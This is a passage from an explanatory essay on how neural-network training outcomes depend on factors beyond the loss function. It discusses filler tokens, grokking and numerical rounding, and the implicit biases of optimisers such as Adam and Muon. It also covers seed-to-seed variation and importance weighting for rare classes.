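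A *neural cellular automaton*, a small network that repeatedly applies one learned rule to every cell, learned this multiplication procedure with 321 parameters. Wei trained it for 15 seconds on numbers of two to six bits. It then multiplied every sampled pair correctly at all tested lengths up to 4,096 bits, 683 times the longest training length.

This result is impressive, but it addresses a different question from the one Bai and colleagues asked. The grid already contains the partial products, so the network only has to add and carry. Its input also marks whether each cell holds an odd or an even number, which makes binary carrying easier. Most importantly, Wei trained the network on intermediate grids, each paired with the correct next grid, rather than on final answers. The loss therefore supervised every step of the algorithm, which is denser supervision than the auxiliary loss on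 running sums provides. The experiment doesn't show whether training on the grid would succeed with the ordinary loss.

Wei also trained five other networks on the same grids: three versions of the transformer, the sequence model Mamba, and a small network that processes one cell at a time. Wei reports that all five predicted single steps perfectly but scored 0% when they had to repeat the step on numbers longer than those in training. The single-step claim is hard to accept for the last network, because a cell's next value depends on a neighbour that is not in the network's input. The claim is plausible for the transformers, and it means that a perfect score on the training loss did not ensure they had learned a rule that works on larger grids.

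Even the cellular automaton's success depended on the random seed when Wei made the model smaller. With 81 parameters, 3 of 10 runs found a rule that worked on long numbers, compared with 9 of 10 with 161 parameters and all 10 with 321. The three successes show that 81 parameters are enough, so the seven failures came from training. Most of the failed runs misaligned the carries.

The two diagnoses have more in common than Wei's criticism suggests. Wei accepts that a transformer reading digits on one line faces long-range dependencies, and disputes only that they are inherent to multiplication. Neither side thinks the ordinary loss rewards wrong answers. Both attribute the difficulty to how the network has to combine information, and both remedies need someone who knows long multiplication to supply its intermediate results. Two further experiments could distinguish the explanations. One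 would train the cellular automaton on final products only, and the other would give the two-layer transformer all the partial products while keeping the ordinary loss. Neither paper reports either experiment.

### Dots in place of working

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (Pfau, Merrill and Bowman, 2024) tested whether a transformer could make use of *filler tokens*, a row of dots between the question and the answer. The dots carry no information, but each one adds a position at which the network can compute something.

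In the main task, 3SUM, the network gets a list of digit tuples and must decide whether any three of them add up to a multiple of ten in every place. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. One way to solve the problem is to compute the sum of every pair and check whether a third entry cancels it. The pairs don't depend on one another, so a network could work on all of them at once, one at each dot.

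Pfau and colleagues trained a transformer with 34 million parameters on an equal mixture of examples with dots before the answer and examples with the pair sums written out. On lists of 12 entries with three digits each, it then answered every problem correctly with dots, while networks trained to answer immediately reached 66%, close to guessing. They also froze most of a network trained this way and retrained only its last attention layer to answer with fewer dots. Its accuracy rose with the number of dots available, which indicates that the network was doing useful computation while processing them.

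The network learned this only from a particular kind of training data. When Pfau and colleagues trained it on examples with dots alone, using lists of 14 entries, accuracy stayed near 71% for all three random seeds, no better than without dots. Networks trained on the mixture solved lists of that length almost perfectly, so the network was capable of the task. More natural written reasoning, in which each step depends on the result of the one before, didn't help. In eight of nine runs the network failed to transfer this reasoning to the dots, and in the ninth it seems to have made little use of them.

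The final answer is scored the same way whether the network sees dots or pair sums, so the loss on that answer doesn't predict the outcome. Someone who also knew the training data might have guessed it, because dots don't indicate what the network should compute at those positions, and step-by-step reasoning doesn't split into parts that a network can compute in parallel.

That guess would have been wrong for much larger models. Tests in 2023 found that filler did not help commercial language models. Pfau and colleagues thought the models of their time were unlikely to benefit from it, but expected the ability to emerge if ordinary text supplied the right kind of examples. *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026) reports that it has emerged in some models without any training aimed at filler. On small systems of equations, filler raised accuracy from 31% to 61%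 for DeepSeek V3 and from 18% to 36% for Kimi K2, both large models with publicly available weights. A third model of comparable size gained little on one task and nothing on addition. These tasks differ from 3SUM, so the small-model result still stands, but it did not reliably predict what broad training at scale would produce.

### A flat curve with progress underneath

The stalled multiplication loss looks much like the early part of a sparse parity run, where the label depends on only k of n input bits. The 2022 experiments by Barak and colleagues are now a standard reference for training curves that stay flat and then drop suddenly. They trained networks ranging from a single unit to a small transformer, using three loss functions, on inputs of up to 30 bits, of which up to four determined the label. A configuration counted as successful if at least 5 of 25 runs solved the problem within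 100,000 steps at one of four learning rates. All the main configurations met this lenient standard.

Barak and colleagues found several reasons to reject the simplest explanation for a long wait followed by sudden success, which is that SGD wanders at random until it happens on the right bits. A random search sometimes succeeds early, but in a million trials no run did. Runs that started from the same weights but saw different data took about the same time, while runs with different starting weights varied widely, so the time to success depended mainly on the initial weights.

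The starting gradient often contains a little information about which bits matter. Suppose that k of the n input bits are relevant, with k even and n odd, and that a single ReLU unit starts with all its weights equal to 1. The gradient for each weight is a correlation, which is slightly stronger for the relevant bits than for the others. The difference is of the order of n^(−(k−1)/2), or about 1/360 for four relevant bits out of 51. Averaging over a large enough batch reveals it, and the batch size needed grows roughly as n^(k−1). With smaller batches, many steps add up to a similar effect, and the relevant weights gradually grow larger than the others. Accuracy hardly changes during this time, because the output is useful only once the relevant bits jointly dominate. Barak and colleagues proved that, for an idealised network with at least three relevant bits, the error stays at 49% or more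 for nearly all of the time before gradient flow succeeds.

The largest distance any weight has moved from its starting value also reveals progress. It grows during the flat stretch and behaves differently when the labels are noise, and an engineer can compute it without knowing which bits matter. Before training, n and k can be used to estimate roughly how long the wait will be, though the growth rate measured on small problems underestimates the wait on larger ones. Neither the distance nor the estimate can be obtained from the loss function alone.

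### When rounding stops the learning

Prieto, Barsbey and colleagues (2025), in *Grokking at the Edge of Numerical Stability*, studied tasks on which computer arithmetic fails to calculate the loss correctly, and these also included sparse parity. Their subject was *grokking*, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later starts to get new ones right. A common test is addition modulo 113, in which the network is trained on some of the possible pairs of numbers and has to work out the rest. Grokking on small training sets usually requires weight decay, which shrinks all the weights slightly at each step. Without it, the network usually memorises the examples and never improves on new ones.

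The cause lies in the *softmax*, the formula that turns a classifier's scores into probabilities. Let m be the margin by which the score of the correct answer exceeds the combined scores of the others. The usual loss, called cross-entropy, is then

L = log(1 + e⁻ᵐ).

The cross-entropy loss on a training example is log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), where m measures how far the correct answer's score exceeds the others. The loss approaches zero as m grows but never reaches it. Once a network gets every training example right, it can keep lowering the loss by scaling up its scores, which leaves its predictions unchanged. Prieto and colleagues found that the updates do point largely in this direction after memorisation. In 32-bit arithmetic, however, adding e⁻ᵐ to 1 gives exactly 1 once m passes about 16.6. The computed loss then becomes exactly zero, and so does the part of the gradient that pushes up the correct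 answer's score.

On larger training sets, the network began to generalise without weight decay, then stopped when part of the gradient rounded to zero. It stopped later in 64-bit arithmetic. Deliberately setting the same part of the gradient to zero had a very similar effect, which is good evidence that the zeros cause the halt. Prieto and colleagues then replaced the exponential in the softmax with a function that grows only linearly, called StableMax. Networks that had been stuck at chance level now learned modular addition and sparse parity without weight decay. They also wrote an optimiser that removes the part of each update that only scales the weights, and networks trained with it generalised quickly, without a long phase of memorising.

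StableMax is a different loss function, so its success doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. *A Fix for Softmax and Cross-Entropy* (Barron, Gnanapragasam and Tschannen, 2026) keeps the same loss and changes only how its slope is calculated. For the correct answer, standard software computes the slope as 1/(1 + e⁻ᵐ) − 1, where m is the margin. The paper instead uses −e⁻ᵐ/(1 + e⁻ᵐ), which is mathematically equal but doesn't round to zero until m is about 88. On one modular task without weight decay, the two versions performed equally until the margin reached 16.6, when test accuracy was 61%. Accuracy then fell to 23% with the standard version and rose to 85% with the repaired one.

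The drop comes from an interaction with Adam, which divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. That size shrinks while the gradients are zero, so when a few examples slip back below the threshold and their gradients return, Adam divides them by a tiny number and takes a huge step. The drop was much smaller with weight decay, where accuracy on modular addition averaged 94% against 100%. Barron and colleagues say that margins this large are uncommon in standard large-scale training.

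No one could have predicted any of this from the written loss function, since both programs implement the same one. But an engineer who knew the optimiser's settings could have seen the danger. Adam adds a small constant ε to the number it divides by, and Barron and colleagues calculate that, with weight decay, the margin stops growing near log(1/ε). Their experiments on modular addition match the formula. At the usual ε of 10⁻⁸, the margin would settle at about 18.4, so the run hits the 32-bit threshold of 16.6 first. At 10⁻⁷, the margin settles at about 16.1, which is below the threshold.

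## Experiments that keep the loss and change the optimiser or the random seed

When several models fit the training data equally well, the optimiser and the random seed help determine which one a run produces. Researchers measure this by fixing the architecture, the data and the loss, and changing one other part of the training setup. For simple classifiers they don't need an experiment, because theorists have worked out which solutions the common optimisers reach.

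### Two optimisers and one training example

A simple example is a classifier that multiplies two inputs by weights w₁ and w₂, adds the results to get a score, and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. Its only training example is the input (2, 1), labelled positive, which has the score m = 2w₁ + w₂. Once m is positive, scaling up the weights keeps lowering the usual loss, log(1 + e⁻ᵐ), without changing any answer, as in the rounding experiments. The weights therefore grow throughout training, and only their direction affects the classifier's answers. Any direction that gives the training example a positive score can bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero.

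The gradient is always a multiple of (2, 1), because the first input is twice as large as the second. Gradient descent starting from zero therefore moves along (2, 1). The slopes for w₁ are always twice those for w₂, but Adam's division by the recent size of each weight's slopes cancels the difference, so both weights grow equally, along (1, 1). The two classifiers give opposite answers on the new input (−1, 1.5):

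| | Gradient descent | Adam |
|---|---|---|
| Direction of the weights | (2, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Training loss in the limit | 0 | 0 |
| Score on (−1, 1.5) | −0.5 | +0.5 |
| Training score ÷ ℓ2 norm of the weights | 2.24 | 2.12 |
| Training score ÷ ℓ∞ norm of the weights | 2.5 | 3 |

The ℓ2 norm is the ordinary length of the weight vector, and the ℓ∞ norm is the size of its largest entry. A classifier's margin is its lowest score on any training example divided by the norm of its weights, where a score counts as negative if the answer is wrong. The weight direction (2, 1) has the largest ℓ2 margin, and (1, 1) has the largest ℓ∞ margin.

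Changing the optimiser can change which linear classifier training approaches, even when the loss stays the same. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that gradient descent on a linear classifier tends to the largest ℓ2 margin whenever some linear classifier can label all the training data correctly. Zhang and colleagues proved in 2024 that Adam tends to the largest ℓ∞ margin if we ignore its small constant ε.

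Muon, an optimiser that several developers of language models have adopted, works on whole weight matrices. Any matrix is a sum of simple components, each with a strength called a singular value, and an idealised form of Muon sets every nonzero singular value in an update to 1. If the training example is the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, gradient descent moves the weights in the direction of that matrix, while idealised Muon moves them in the direction of the matrix with 1 and 1 on its diagonal. Muon's direction has the largest margin under the spectral norm, which is a matrix's largest singular value.

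Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended these results from linear classifiers to networks in which multiplying all the parameters by α multiplies the output by a fixed power of α. For the network u·v·x from the first section, that power is 2. They assume that the learning rate decays suitably and that the direction of the parameters converges to one that classifies every training example correctly. This direction then satisfies the first-order conditions for the largest margin, under the ℓ∞ norm for Adam and under a norm built from the layers' spectral norms for Muon. A direction can satisfy these conditions without having the largest margin.

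For linear classifiers, then, we can calculate the result of training without running it, but only if we know the optimiser as well as the loss and the data.

### How long the limit takes

The margin theorems describe what happens when training continues forever. Suppose gradient descent starts at (0, 1) instead of at zero. The starting weights give the new input (−1, 1.5) a score of 1.5, and the score changes sign only once the weights have grown to (6, 4), where the training example has a score of 16. The slope of the loss shrinks roughly as e⁻ᵐ, where m is the training example's score, so this takes about 1.8 million units of time, or 18 million steps at a learning rate of 0.1. A run of ordinary length would end with a classifier that gives the new input the opposite sign from the one the theorem predicts.

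The constant ε also changes the limit. Once the slopes are much smaller than ε, Adam divides every weight's step by nearly the same number and becomes a form of gradient descent. Wang and colleagues proved in 2021 that Adam with ε tends towards the ℓ2 margin. Gronich and Vardi leave ε out because it is usually negligible in an actual run.

Muon has a similar constant, and *From Spectral to Frobenius* (Wu, Mansouri and Zhu, October 2026) proves that it can remove Muon's bias on linear classifiers. Calculating exact singular values is slow, so the standard program divides the gradient by its size plus 10⁻⁷ and then applies a polynomial five times, which pushes the singular values roughly towards 1. Near zero, the polynomial multiplies by 3.44, so five applications multiply by about 485. When the gradient is tiny, the whole procedure therefore multiplies it by a constant, as gradient descent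 does, and Muon ends at the same direction as gradient descent. If the 10⁻⁷ is replaced by zero and the polynomial still runs a fixed number of times, the direction may match neither the prediction for gradient descent nor the one for exact Muon.

The proof does not settle what happens in runs of practical length. For the matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal, the approximation is good only once the gradient has fallen to around 10⁻¹⁰. That corresponds to a training score of about 24, but the standard 32-bit calculation already rounds the slope to zero at 16.6. For this example at Muon's default settings, the theorem also requires a learning rate below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is far too small for real training. The result does show that a theorem about idealised Muon does not automatically apply to the program people run.

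### One feature at a time or all at once

The choice of optimiser can also change the order in which a network learns. In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) first compared gradient descent with a simplified Muon on two-layer linear networks. From small initial weights, gradient descent learns the components of the target one at a time, strongest first. Before learning each one, it stays near a saddle point for a time proportional to 1/s, where s is the component's strength, so a component of strength 4 takes about a quarter as long as one of strength 1. The simplified Muon avoids the saddles and learns both components at the same speed. It finishes each in a time proportional to √s, so it finishes the weaker one first.

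Gradient descent tends to pass through simple solutions before complicated ones, which researchers call a simplicity bias. Dragutinović and colleagues looked for tasks where losing this bias matters. In one, a linear network was trained to translate four numbers from seven input formats into seven output formats, using only 14 of the 49 format pairs. SGD and a simplified version of Muon both brought the training loss to essentially zero, but only the network trained with SGD also gave correct answers on the other 35 pairs. Its hidden layer used about four independent directions, the number the task needs. The Muon network used many more, which suggests that it had memorised each pair separately.

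The same pattern appeared in a small transformer trained to continue sequences of numbers around a circle of eight. The training sequences moved forward in steps of 1, 2 or 3 and backward in steps of 1 or 3. After training with SGD, the network continued sequences with backward steps of 2 nearly as well as those with forward steps of 2. The network trained with Muon learned the steps in its training data but did poorly on backward steps of 2.

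SGD doesn't always do better than Muon. Dragutinović and colleagues added one pixel to images of handwritten digits, in a position that gave away the label, and tested the networks on images without it. When the pixel was faint, the best SGD network relied more on the digit and did better. When it was bright, the pixel became the stronger feature, SGD learned it first, and Muon did better. Predicting which optimiser would do better therefore requires knowing how strong the misleading feature is. These are toy tasks, and a task built to hide part of the data can exaggerate the difference between optimisers.

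### Forgetting earlier tasks

*Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* (Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues, 2025) compares optimisers on tasks learned one after another. The researchers trained a network with one hidden layer on three versions of a set of handwritten digits, each with the pixels scrambled in a different order. They used SGD, AdamW (a version of Adam with separate weight decay) and Shampoo, which corrects each step for how changing one weight affects the gradients of others. They tuned each optimiser separately and started all three from the same ten initialisations.

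After training on all three tasks, the networks trained with Shampoo had the highest average test accuracy. Training on each task stopped when its test error was lowest, so the advantage came from forgetting less of the earlier tasks. The Shampoo networks also had a lower effective rank, meaning their hidden units varied along fewer independent directions. Pascanu and colleagues had expected this because they thought that SGD overshoots and then corrects itself, and that these wasted movements spread information over more of the network than it needs.

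In a second test, a network was trained on the digits in pairs, first 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on, with one pass through the data for each pair. With Adam, it ended up accurate only on the last pair, and lowering the learning rate didn't help. With Shampoo, it also forgot earlier pairs but kept some accuracy on them.

Pascanu and colleagues describe these examples as closer to thought experiments than to a proposed method, and the networks are tiny. The effect on rank is also the opposite of the one in the format-translation experiment, even though Shampoo without its accumulated history makes the same kind of update as Muon. Closely related optimisers can therefore raise the rank on one task and lower it on another, so it is unsafe to assume that Muon-like optimisers produce higher rank.

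### Rotating the parameters

Many networks multiply two weight matrices, as W = UVᵀ. Rotating U and V in the same way leaves W unchanged, so the network computes the same function and has the same loss. Singh (2026), in *The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does*, studied how this rotation affects training.

Two networks that give the same output can give different outputs after one step of Adam, even when a step of gradient descent keeps them equal. Let U and V each be a pair of numbers, with output u₁v₁ + u₂v₂ and target 1, and start from U = (0, 0) and V = (1, 0). With learning rate η, the first step of either gradient descent or Adam moves U to (η, 0), so the output becomes η. Rotating the start by 45 degrees gives V = (0.71, 0.71) and leaves the initial output at 0. Gradient descent then moves U to (0.71η, 0.71η), and the output is again η. Adam's first step has the same size for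 every weight with a nonzero slope, so it moves U to (η, η) and the output becomes 1.41η.

Singh tested nine optimisers on a problem with many exact solutions. The target was a 40-by-40 matrix built from three components, and the training data were about 460 random weighted sums of its 1,600 entries. All nine optimisers brought the training loss below 10⁻⁷. The distance between the learned matrix and the target, relative to the target's size, was 0.57 for Adam and 0.20 for scalar-Adam, a variant that divides all the steps by one shared number. The four rotation-equivariant optimisers, including gradient descent and Muon, never exceeded 0.313 at their best learning rates, and the other five, including Adam, never fell below 0.337.

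That boundary is narrow, and two optimisers did not follow the pattern on larger matrices. The rotation also explains only about 30% of the error gap between Adam and scalar-Adam, which is less than the title suggests. When Singh changed Adam so that it respected the rotation but still used different step sizes for different rows, the error fell only from 0.57 to 0.46. The rest of the gap comes from Adam's uneven step sizes, which weaken the tendency to fit strong components first. Those step sizes also make Adam faster, since scalar-Adam needed about eight times as many steps.

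Singh trained models to fill in missing measurements in images with many colour bands and compared them at the same training loss. Adam's solution was at least 293 times further from gradient descent's than scalar-Adam's was. Lowering the learning rate to 10⁻⁷ made little difference, so large steps don't explain the gap. Gradient descent had the lower error on unseen measurements in the two main scenes when Singh chose the learning rates from training data alone, but the ranking varied from scene to scene when he chose the best rate for each optimiser.

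Singh also found that Muon recovered the matrix better when the target was built from exactly three components, but gradient descent did better once more than about 4% of the target's energy (the sum of its squared entries) lay outside the top three components. As in the pixel experiment, the better optimiser depended on a property of the data.

### Equal error and different predictions

The experiments so far used problems with known answers. In *Same Error, Different Function*, Cortesi, Crippa and colleagues (2026) trained networks on a task where nobody knows the right answer and much of the outcome is noise. The networks forecast the next day's volatility, a measure of how much a price moves, for the shares in the S&P 500 index. The researchers combined four architectures with SGD, Adam and Muon, and ran each of the 12 combinations with 13 seeds.

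The average errors ranged from about 0.575 to 0.591 on a normalised scale, and 59 of the 66 pairwise comparisons showed no statistically detectable difference. A simple linear model did slightly better than all of them. To separate the optimiser's effect from chance, Cortesi and colleagues then gave pairs of optimisers the same starting weights and the same batches in the same order. In 11 of 12 comparisons, the predictions were 1.3 to 7.8 times further apart than those of repeated runs with one optimiser. The exception was the transformer with Adam and Muon, where changing the optimiser moved the predictions no further than rerunning did.

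The predictions from two optimisers differed moderately, by 5% to 17% of the typical forecast error, while the size of the errors differed by less than 0.7%. The differences mattered more once someone acted on the forecasts. Portfolios built by ranking shares by predicted volatility earned similar returns for their risk, but the amount of trading they required differed by up to 58%. The researchers tuned the learning rate and weight decay separately for each combination, so the comparison is between optimisers with their tuned settings rather than between update rules alone.

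Language models with nearly the same pre-training loss can also differ in how well they do on later tasks. Liu, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream*, trained models to fill in missing words and then tested them on other tasks. On text from an artificial grammar, two transformers with 235 million parameters reached losses of 3.204 and 3.206 but scored 89.9% and 83.1% on a later classification task. The weaker one had an extra training objective designed to spoil later performance, so the comparison shows that bad low-loss models exist, but not that ordinary training finds them. A fairer test removed weight decay and dropout, two standard measures against overfitting. The loss stayed at 1.85, and accuracy fell by much less, from 84.4% to 83.0% on one task and from 90.8% to 89.5% on another.

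### Runs that differ only in the seed

Engineers often take a model that someone else has trained on a large amount of text and continue training it on a small dataset for a particular task, which they call fine-tuning. Bui and Wang (2026), in *Dynamic Scaled Gradient Descent for Stable Fine-Tuning for Classifications*, did this on six language tasks with ten seeds each and no other change. The table gives the mean accuracy in percent and the standard deviation between seeds for RoBERTa-large, a language model from 2019, and Llama-3.2-1B, a newer one with about a billion parameters:

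| Task | RoBERTa-large | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|
| MultiRC | 74.1 ± 14.5 | 62.5 ± 0.8 |
| COPA | 74.7 ± 15.7 | 79.4 ± 6.1 |
| RTE | 76.2 ± 15.4 | 79.5 ± 1.8 |
| BoolQ | 83.2 ± 7.4 | 74.0 ± 3.9 |
| MRPC | 84.9 ± 5.3 | 86.7 ± 1.1 |
| CoLA | 79.0 ± 8.5 | 84.1 ± 0.8 |

The standard deviation is 15 points because in some runs the model collapses and gives the same label to every input. A collapsed model scores 55% on COPA. If four runs in ten collapsed and the other six reached 88%, the mean would be 74.8% and the standard deviation about 16 points, close to what Bui and Wang measured.

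They trace the collapses to gradients that partly cancel. In a failed run on COPA, the gradient from correctly classified examples pointed against the gradient from misclassified ones in 90% of the steps, and the model stopped improving although its training error was still high. These runs are optimisation failures. Shrinking the gradient from correctly classified examples, which amounts to reweighting the loss, raised RoBERTa-large's average accuracy from 78.7% to 85.8% and cut the average standard deviation from 11.1 to 1.4.

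On other tasks, every run fits its training data, but the seed determines whether the network handles harder inputs. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small transformers to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, using hundreds of seeds for each network size. At many sizes, the networks split into one cluster that could add the longer numbers and another that mostly couldn't. Single-layer networks never could, despite perfect accuracy on the lengths they had trained on. The share of successful seeds rose gradually with network size.

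Variation between random seeds matters for claims that an ability appears suddenly at a certain model size. Someone who trains one network per size may see a failure at one size and a success at the next, and mistake that for a threshold. Zhao and colleagues argue that a sudden jump often reflects a gradual change in the probability of success. Scores from different seeds still fell into two clusters when the researchers replaced all-or-nothing accuracy with a continuous measure based on the loss, so the scoring method didn't create the clusters.

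They also tested this on a real language model, Qwen2.5 with 0.5 billion parameters. Training it from scratch 80 times would have taken too much compute, so they made 80 copies, replaced the last layers of each with different random weights, and trained them further on news text mixed with questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam. When 10% of the data were exam questions, some copies scored about 0% on the exam and others 25% or more. Random guessing gives 25%, so the difference was mostly whether a copy had learned to answer with one of the options. With more than 20% exam questions, all 80 copies learned to do this. A version with 1.5 billion parameters learned it consistently at 10%.

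### Whole training runs

Results vary less across seeds when models are trained in full from scratch than when only their last layers are replaced. In *PolyPythias*, Van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained language models of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. All 50 runs used the same text and settings, and the seed determined the starting weights and how documents were packed into batches. Within each size, average accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds. The only two outliers were at the largest size, and they were also the only runs whose loss spiked during training.

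Individual answers agreed less. The researchers measured agreement with the statistic κ, which is 0 when two models agree as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Between seeds, κ settled at about 0.5, which on a test with four equally popular options means the same answer on about 62% of questions. Part of the disagreement probably reflects what the models hadn't learned, because small models guess on many questions and two guesses will often differ.

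The 2026 paper *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* used models from the same suite, at the same five sizes and with ten initialisations each. It found that individual abilities appeared abruptly and at random during training, when the network learned the attention patterns the task needs. An average over many tests can be stable while individual abilities vary, because one run may learn a skill early and another may learn it late.

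### How far large networks agree

There is a long-standing argument that changing the optimiser or the random seed should make little difference to the trained model, and that the optimiser mostly affects speed. Pascanu and colleagues, who argue against this view, recount that theory and experiments in the 2010s suggested that all local minima in sufficiently large networks perform about as well as the global one. Later work found that good solutions often lie in connected regions, so that averaging the weights of two trained models gives a third that is nearly as good.

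Several results support the view that the loss largely predicts what training produces. In the image classifiers that Das and colleagues trained, a well-tuned recipe closed the gap between initialisations. Van der Wal and colleagues tested what their models' internal representations contained, such as grammatical roles and the names of people and places, and found them similar across seeds. Singh reports that a properly tuned Adam is hard to beat. He also trained pairs of transformers that started as rotated copies of each other. Averaging the weights of two copies trained from scratch with Adam raised the loss slightly, by 0.05, but averaging copies fine-tuned from GPT-2 small, a public language model, did not raise it. Shared pre-training seems to keep later runs close together.

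Much of this evidence concerns averages on data like the training data, but the largest differences appeared on format pairs left out of the training set, on sums longer than any the network had been trained on, and in predictions for individual shares. A developer who checks only the test loss would miss them. It is hard to establish how large these differences are in the biggest language models. Van der Wal and colleagues stopped at 410 million parameters because of the cost. Dragutinović and colleagues point out that nobody yet knows how to train at large scale with plain SGD, because the runs become unstable, so the most informative comparison, between Muon and plain SGD, isn't available at that scale.

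## Losses built to produce a particular kind of model

Researchers who want a model with a particular property often design the loss function to favour that property. When training produces a model without it, comparing that model's loss with the intended model's loss helps to find the cause. A higher loss for the intended model suggests that the loss function was misspecified, a lower loss suggests that optimisation failed, and equal losses suggest that something other than the loss determined which solution training reached.

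### Extra weight for rare groups

If one class has ten times as many training examples as another, a classifier tends to do worse on the rare class. The classical remedy, importance weighting, multiplies the loss on each example by a weight, usually one divided by its class's share of the data, so that each class contributes equally to the total.

Byrd and Lipton (2018), in *What is the Effect of Importance Weighting in Deep Learning?*, trained networks to tell cats from dogs, weighting the loss by class at ratios from 256:1 in favour of cats to 256:1 in favour of dogs. The weighting clearly affected how many test photographs the networks labelled as dogs early in training, but had almost no effect after 1,000 passes through the data. Removing training photographs of one class shifted the predictions towards the other class, and weighting the loss to compensate did not shift them back.

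A classifier with two training examples shows how this happens. It computes the score wx + b and answers "positive" if the score is above zero. The positive example is at x = 1, and the negative example, which stands for the rare class, is at x = −1 and has a weight of 10. Let m₁ = w + b and m₂ = w − b, which are positive when the classifier gets the corresponding example right. The loss is

L = log(1 + e^(−m₁)) + 10 log(1 + e^(−m₂)).

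Under gradient flow from w = b = 0,

dm₁/dt = 2/(1 + e^(m₁)), dm₂/dt = 20/(1 + e^(m₂)).

The rare example's score therefore follows the same path as the common one's, ten times as fast. Both grow roughly like the logarithm of time, so the difference between them settles at log 10, or about 2.3, while the scores themselves keep growing. The boundary between the classes is at x = (m₂ − m₁)/(m₂ + m₁):

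| Time t | m₁ | m₂ | Boundary |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.79 | 2.90 | 0.57 |
| 100 | 5.28 | 7.60 | 0.18 |
| 10,000 | 9.90 | 12.21 | 0.10 |
| 1,000,000 | 14.51 | 16.81 | 0.07 |

Without weights, the boundary would stay at 0, halfway between the examples. Weighting first places it far from the rare example, as intended, but it then drifts back towards the middle. Any boundary between the two examples can bring the weighted loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the loss doesn't determine where the boundary ends up. Gradient descent tends towards the boundary with the largest margin, as it does on unweighted data. Wang, Chatterji and colleagues (2021) explain in *Is Importance Weighting Incompatible with Interpolating Classifiers?* that the weights don't affect this boundary because a weight of 10 is equivalent to ten copies of an example, and extra copies in the same place don't change the widest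 gap between the classes.

Xu, Ye and Ruan (2021), in *Understanding the role of importance weighting for deep learning*, proved that when a linear classifier can separate the training data, the weights change only how fast gradient descent converges to the largest-margin classifier. The distance to that classifier shrinks in proportion to 1/log t, where t is the number of training steps, so convergence is extremely slow. If no linear classifier separates the data, the weights have a lasting effect because they influence where the classifier makes its unavoidable errors.

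Large networks can fit almost any training set, so they are usually in the separable case even when the real classes overlap. Byrd and Lipton flipped 5% of the training labels, and the weights still eventually had little effect. But the effect can take a long time to fade. Engineers usually fine-tune the language model BERT for three or four passes through the data, while the most extreme weights took more than 100 passes to lose their effect on it. An engineer who stops at the usual point may therefore find that weighting works.

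Varying the weights during training doesn't avoid the problem. *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2022) covers every method that adjusts the weights during training, provided that the weights settle at positive values. In a linear model trained on squared error, each step moves the parameters by a weighted sum of the training inputs. If there are more parameters than examples and the inputs are linearly independent, only one total movement of this kind fits every example exactly, so the weights affect only the route to that solution. The paper extends the result to very wide networks, which behave almost like linear models. The proof assumes that training continues indefinitely.

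### Making the weights last

Weights have a lasting effect when something prevents the network from fitting all its training data. Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019), in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, tested this with group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), which minimises the loss of the worst-off group instead of the average loss. One of their datasets, Waterbirds, shows waterbirds and landbirds against backgrounds of water or land. Only 56 of its 4,795 training photographs show a waterbird on land, so a network can do well on average by looking at the background. In another, CelebA, networks had to recognise hair colour in photographs of celebrities, and few of the blond people were men. The table gives accuracy on the worst-off group of test photographs, in percent:

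| Training | Waterbirds, average loss | Waterbirds, group DRO | CelebA, average loss | CelebA, group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, until convergence | 60.0 | 76.9 | 41.1 | 41.1 |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3 | 84.6 | 37.8 | 86.7 |
| Stopped early | 6.7 | 86.0 | 25.0 | 88.3 |

With standard training, both kinds of network fitted nearly every training photograph, so their loss was close to zero in every group and minimising the worst group's loss could add little. With a strong penalty or early stopping, the networks had to make errors on some training photographs. Networks trained on the average loss made most of these errors in the rare groups. Group DRO prevented this but lowered average accuracy by one to three percentage points. Stopping early also helped on a language task, but a stronger penalty did not. Zhai and colleagues later proved that, in very wide networks,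 a penalty has to noticeably worsen the fit to the training data before the weights on training examples can matter much.

Another approach is to change the loss so that the weights affect its limiting solution. Wang and colleagues traced the problem to the tail of the usual loss, which shrinks exponentially, like e⁻ᵐ. They replaced it with a tail that shrinks like a power of 1/m. In the two-example classifier, a tail of 1/m makes m₂/m₁ settle at 10^(1/3), about 2.15, and the boundary stays at 0.37. In their experiments with neural networks, test accuracy was up to 9% higher with the new loss than with weighted cross-entropy.

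Similar-looking adjustments to the loss can have different effects. *Label-Imbalanced and Group-Sensitive Classification under Overparameterization* (2021) proves that multiplying each class's score by a suitable constant gives rare classes larger margins in linear models. *An Analytical Model for Overparameterized Learning Under Class Imbalance* (2025) shows that when a constant is added to each score instead, gradient descent still converges toward the ordinary maximum-margin solution.

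*Why Loss Re-weighting Works If You Stop Early* (Zhao and Thrampoulidis, 2026) explains why weighting helps early in training. Zhao and Thrampoulidis trained a small network on four classes of handwritten digits, two with 100 examples each and two with 10. With the ordinary loss, the network could tell the two common classes apart by step 40, common classes from rare ones by step 150, and the two rare classes apart only at step 183. With weights, it learned all these distinctions by about step 70. In their simplified model of the network, gradient descent learns the strongest distinctions in the labels first, as it did in the linear networks of Dragutinović and colleagues. Suitable weights make the distinctions equally strong without changing the final solution.

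Weighting can also work when engineers freeze a trained network and retrain only its last layer. The layer has relatively few parameters, so it often can't fit all the examples. Stromberg, Thrampoulidis and Sankar (2025), in *Thumb on the Scale*, calculated the best weight for the rare class in this case, assuming squared error and two classes with Gaussian inputs:

ρ = r + (r − 1)·δ/(2π − δ),

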